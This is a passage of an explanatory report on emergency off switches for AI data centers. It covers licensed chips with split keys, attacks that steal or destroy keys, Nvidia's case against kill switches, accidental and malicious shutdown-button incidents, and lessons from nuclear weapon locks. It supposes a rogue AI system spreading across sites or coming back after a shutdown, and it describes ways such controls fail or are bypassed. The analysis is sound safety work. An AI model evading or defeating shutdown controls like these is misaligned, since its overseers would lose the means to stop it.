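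Chips that need a license to run have a similar problem on a much smaller scale. Each of the security blocks that Petrie would build into a chip performs work the chip needs, so a block that malfunctions could spoil a computation. If each chip had 10,000 blocks, and each block had a one-in-a-million chance of malfunctioning this way in a year, about 1% of chips would be affected annually. Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could prevent legitimate use, and expects the chip industry's usual component checks to limit the risk.

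### Stolen keys, destroyed keys and cut communications

The paper also considers attacks on the system that issues the licenses. The authorizer signs each license with a secret digital key. An attacker who stole the key could issue unlimited licenses and keep the chips running against the authorizer's wishes. Destroying every copy of the key would disable the chips permanently, and cutting the communications would stop them when their current licenses ran out.

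For a remote command that tells computers to stop, the effects are reversed.

| What the attacker does | Chips that stop without a license | Computers that run until they receive a stop command |
|---|---|---|
| Steals the keys | Missed stop | False trip |
| Destroys the keys | False trip, possibly permanent | Missed stop |
| Cuts communications | False trip when the licenses expire | Missed stop |

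A government that mainly fears sabotage should worry more about theft if it uses stop commands, and more about destruction and jamming if it uses licenses.

Petrie recommends protecting against the destruction of keys by keeping encrypted backups in several distant places. Each backup can also be stolen, so Petrie also recommends storing keys in tamper-resistant hardware and requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use them. Suppose n parties each hold one part of the key, with no spare copies, and any k of them can issue a license. A thief must get k parts, while a saboteur must destroy n − k + 1. With five parties and a threshold of three, a thief must steal three parts and a saboteur must destroy three. If all five must cooperate, a thief needs every part, but destroying just one disables the system. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so making both attacks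 harder requires adding more parties.

Another precaution is to use different keys for different batches of chips, which limits the damage if one key is stolen. That matters because Petrie would permanently build the matching public key, which the chip uses to check licenses, into the circuit. This prevents tampering, but the authorizer couldn't replace a compromised key on chips already in use.

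An attacker who found a flaw in the cryptography could forge licenses without the keys, so Petrie suggests building several kinds of block into each chip, including some that can withstand attacks by quantum computers and some that use no cryptography. Someone in the supply chain could also add a hidden way to bypass or misuse the blocks. The proposed defense is to audit the design, then take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips. Sampling might miss a change made to only a few chips, but altering a few wouldn't let an attacker shut down a campus.

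A hand-operated disconnect on site avoids most of these attacks because it has no digital keys or network connection. To misuse it, an enemy would have to get people into the building, or deceive or coerce the staff. They would have to do this 20 times to stop 20 campuses, whereas one successful attack on a central system that controlled all 20 could stop them together. However, officials would also have to reach 20 teams to stop an AI system that had spread across the sites.

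### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, opposes putting any off switch in them. It made its case publicly after Chinese regulators summoned it at the end of July 2025 over fears that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had any such backdoor.

About a week later, NVIDIA went further in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that governments should not require these controls either. The post says a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a permanent flaw that users couldn't fix. It argues that good security relies on several layers of protection, so that no single weakness can disable a system, and that a kill switch would create such a weakness. The company points out that its chips are also used in medical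 scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to say this, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can turn off. But the argument is still serious, because a flaw in a switch built into every chip could affect hospitals as well as AI companies, and replacing the hardware would take years.

Nvidia's main historical example, the Clipper Chip, is weaker than it looks. The US government introduced the chip in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while giving the authorities a way to decrypt them. Nvidia says researchers found flaws that malicious parties could exploit. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze described in 1994, let users keep the encryption while evading the government's access. The chip used a 16-bit checksum to verify the data that the authorities needed, and a user could forge it by trying some of the 65,536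 possible values. This was a missed stop, in the terms used here, and it shows that a government control can fail when needed, but not that an enemy can take it over.

The objection also applies more to some of the designs discussed earlier than to others. Nvidia mostly objects to secret controls that someone can operate remotely without the user's consent. Petrie's proposal is public and has no single point of failure within the chip, although the keys could become one outside it. A breaker between the batteries and the racks requires no change to the chips, and the owner would know where it was.

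Since then, Nvidia has become more willing to track its chips but not to switch them off. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that lets data center owners monitor their chips. It can only read data, not change how the chips operate, and the company repeated that its products have no kill switches. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, mandatory for cloud companies outside the US that rent out its chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that it covers more than 100,000 data center chips.

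Congress is considering a similar distinction between tracking chips and disabling them. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify where advanced chips are, and Nvidia has privately told one of the bill's sponsors that this is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The text quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says only that nobody may read the act as requiring a kill switch, although supporters say that the bill forbids them. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) notes that some critics fear mandatory tracking will lead to more intrusive controls later.

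Tracking is read-only, so someone who breaks into the system can't use it to stop anything. That leaves little risk of a false trip, but it also means tracking can't replace an off switch.

### Buttons that people have pressed

Emergency-off buttons in computer rooms have already cut power when there was no emergency. In January 2005 the blogging site LiveJournal went down after another customer at its Seattle data center pressed one. The power came back long before the site did, because staff had to check and repair the databases.

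Two years later, in April 2007, an insider did the same thing on purpose. After a dispute with his employer, a computer contractor at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, went to the data center late at night, broke the glass over the emergency-off button and pressed it. California did not lose power, but the operator lost its connection to the electricity trading market, and about 20 specialists worked for seven hours to restore the computers.

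A rule requiring two people would probably have stopped both of them. But these buttons exist partly to protect firefighters, who can't wait for a second keyholder. The sensible compromise is to let one person shut down a single room but require two to shut down the campus. If a gigawatt campus had 50 equal rooms, a false trip in one would cost about $5.5 million a day in sales, compared with $274 million for the whole site.

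Restoring power after a shutdown may add to the damage. In May 2017 British Airways canceled hundreds of flights and stranded about 75,000 passengers after an engineer disconnected the power at a data center near Heathrow. No emergency button was involved. The head of the airline's parent company said that most of the harm came from a surge when the power was reconnected, and put the cost at about £80 million (roughly $100 million).

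A switch is also more useful to a blackmailer the longer a restart takes. A threat to stop a campus for an hour isn't worth much, but a threat to destroy the only keys to its chips could be worth billions. The checks in the two-person restart proposed earlier keep a rogue AI system from coming back, but they also prolong the outage after a false trip. Staff could shorten the delay by preparing a quick inspection for when they already know that someone pressed the button by mistake.

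### What nuclear weapons can teach

The designers of nuclear weapons have faced a similar problem for decades. A weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the "always/never dilemma".

In the early 1960s, the United States kept many nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe. Members of Congress worried that the few guards there couldn't stop a rogue officer or a foreign government from taking one. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for weapons assigned to NATO. The early locks were mechanical combination locks. Later versions blocked the arming circuits electronically and could disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses.

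Nuclear weapons have code locks to protect against someone who has the weapon but lacks the code, and a two-person rule to protect against a single insider with legitimate access. Under that rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. To launch a Minuteman missile, two officers must turn keys at the same time, at stations too far apart for one person to reach both, and normally a crew at another launch center must do the same.

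No US nuclear weapon has ever exploded without authorization, but it is unclear how much the locks contributed, because nobody knows how many people would have tried to detonate one if there were no locks. Other devices protect against accidents, such as components designed to fail early in a fire so that a damaged weapon can't detonate.

The armed forces sometimes resisted the locks because they feared being unable to launch when ordered, much as data center owners might resist an off switch because they fear a false shutdown. The US Navy worried that a submarine cut off from its commanders couldn't receive a code, and until the 1990s its crews could physically launch their missiles without one from outside. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that the Air Force had set its missiles' codes to eight zeros until 1977 so that they wouldn't delay a launch. The Air Force denies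 this. If Blair was right, people who feared a delayed launch had quietly disabled the protection against an unauthorized one. Data center staff who feared a false shutdown might likewise disable an off switch, which is another reason for surprise drills.

The comparison with weapons fails because a data center normally has to keep running, while a weapon stays off until it is used. A broken weapon can safely remain a dud, especially when the country has thousands of others, but a data center that stops whenever something breaks is useless to its owner. Chip licensing is the closest equivalent to a coded lock because both make stolen equipment useless, although a chip needs repeated license renewals to keep working.

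A nuclear explosion can't be reversed, but a data center can usually restart after a false trip. The nuclear precedent therefore supports requiring two people for the act that might be irreversible, which at a data center is more likely to be restarting a dangerous AI system than stopping a safe one. It supports a two-person rule for stopping only where a false trip could also do lasting harm, such as at a site that the armed forces depend on in a war.

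### When a switch is worth the risk

A switch is worth having if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the harm it is expected to cause:

q × s × L > f × C

Here q is the yearly chance that the site needs an emergency shutdown, s is the chance that the switch then works in time, and L is the loss avoided. The yearly chance of a false trip is f, and each false trip costs C.

For illustration, suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a false trip that costs $100 million. That is about what British Airways lost, and equals nine hours of sales at a gigawatt campus. The expected cost is $5 million a year. If the switch has a 50% chance of preventing a $100 billion catastrophe, it saves $50 billion on average each time it is needed, so it breaks even if the yearly chance of needing it is 1 in 10,000. Adding $3.6 million a year for the three-person staff raises the break-even chance to about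 1 in 5,800.

If wartime sabotage creates a 1% yearly chance of a false trip that costs $20 billion, the expected cost is $200 million a year, and the break-even chance rises to 1 in 250. A $20 billion loss would equal 73 days of the campus's sales, so most of it would have to fall on the people and armed forces relying on the site.

Nobody knows most of these inputs. The cost of a peacetime trip is the easiest to estimate, because companies know their sales and have been through outages. But nobody has yet had to cut a data center's power to stop a rogue AI system, so there is no record to calculate q from, and L could be anything from a few million dollars to the loss of civilization. The success rate depends heavily on how soon people notice the danger. If the success rate were 5% instead of 50%, the break-even chances would be ten times higher, at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 25.

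The chance of wartime sabotage is just as uncertain, and it is easy to miscount. f should include only the extra false trips that the switch makes possible, because an enemy who could already stop the campus by hacking its power plant or bombing its cooling units gains little from the switch. Similarly, q should include only emergencies that the operator's existing breakers and software wouldn't have ended.

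The calculation is still useful for comparing sites. If a wartime shutdown of a campus that only trains new models cost $1 billion instead of $20 billion, and the other wartime figures stayed the same, the break-even chance would fall from 1 in 250 to 1 in 5,000. At a site that runs military or emergency services, the owner could reduce it similarly by keeping a standby site ready, so that stopping the main one did less harm.
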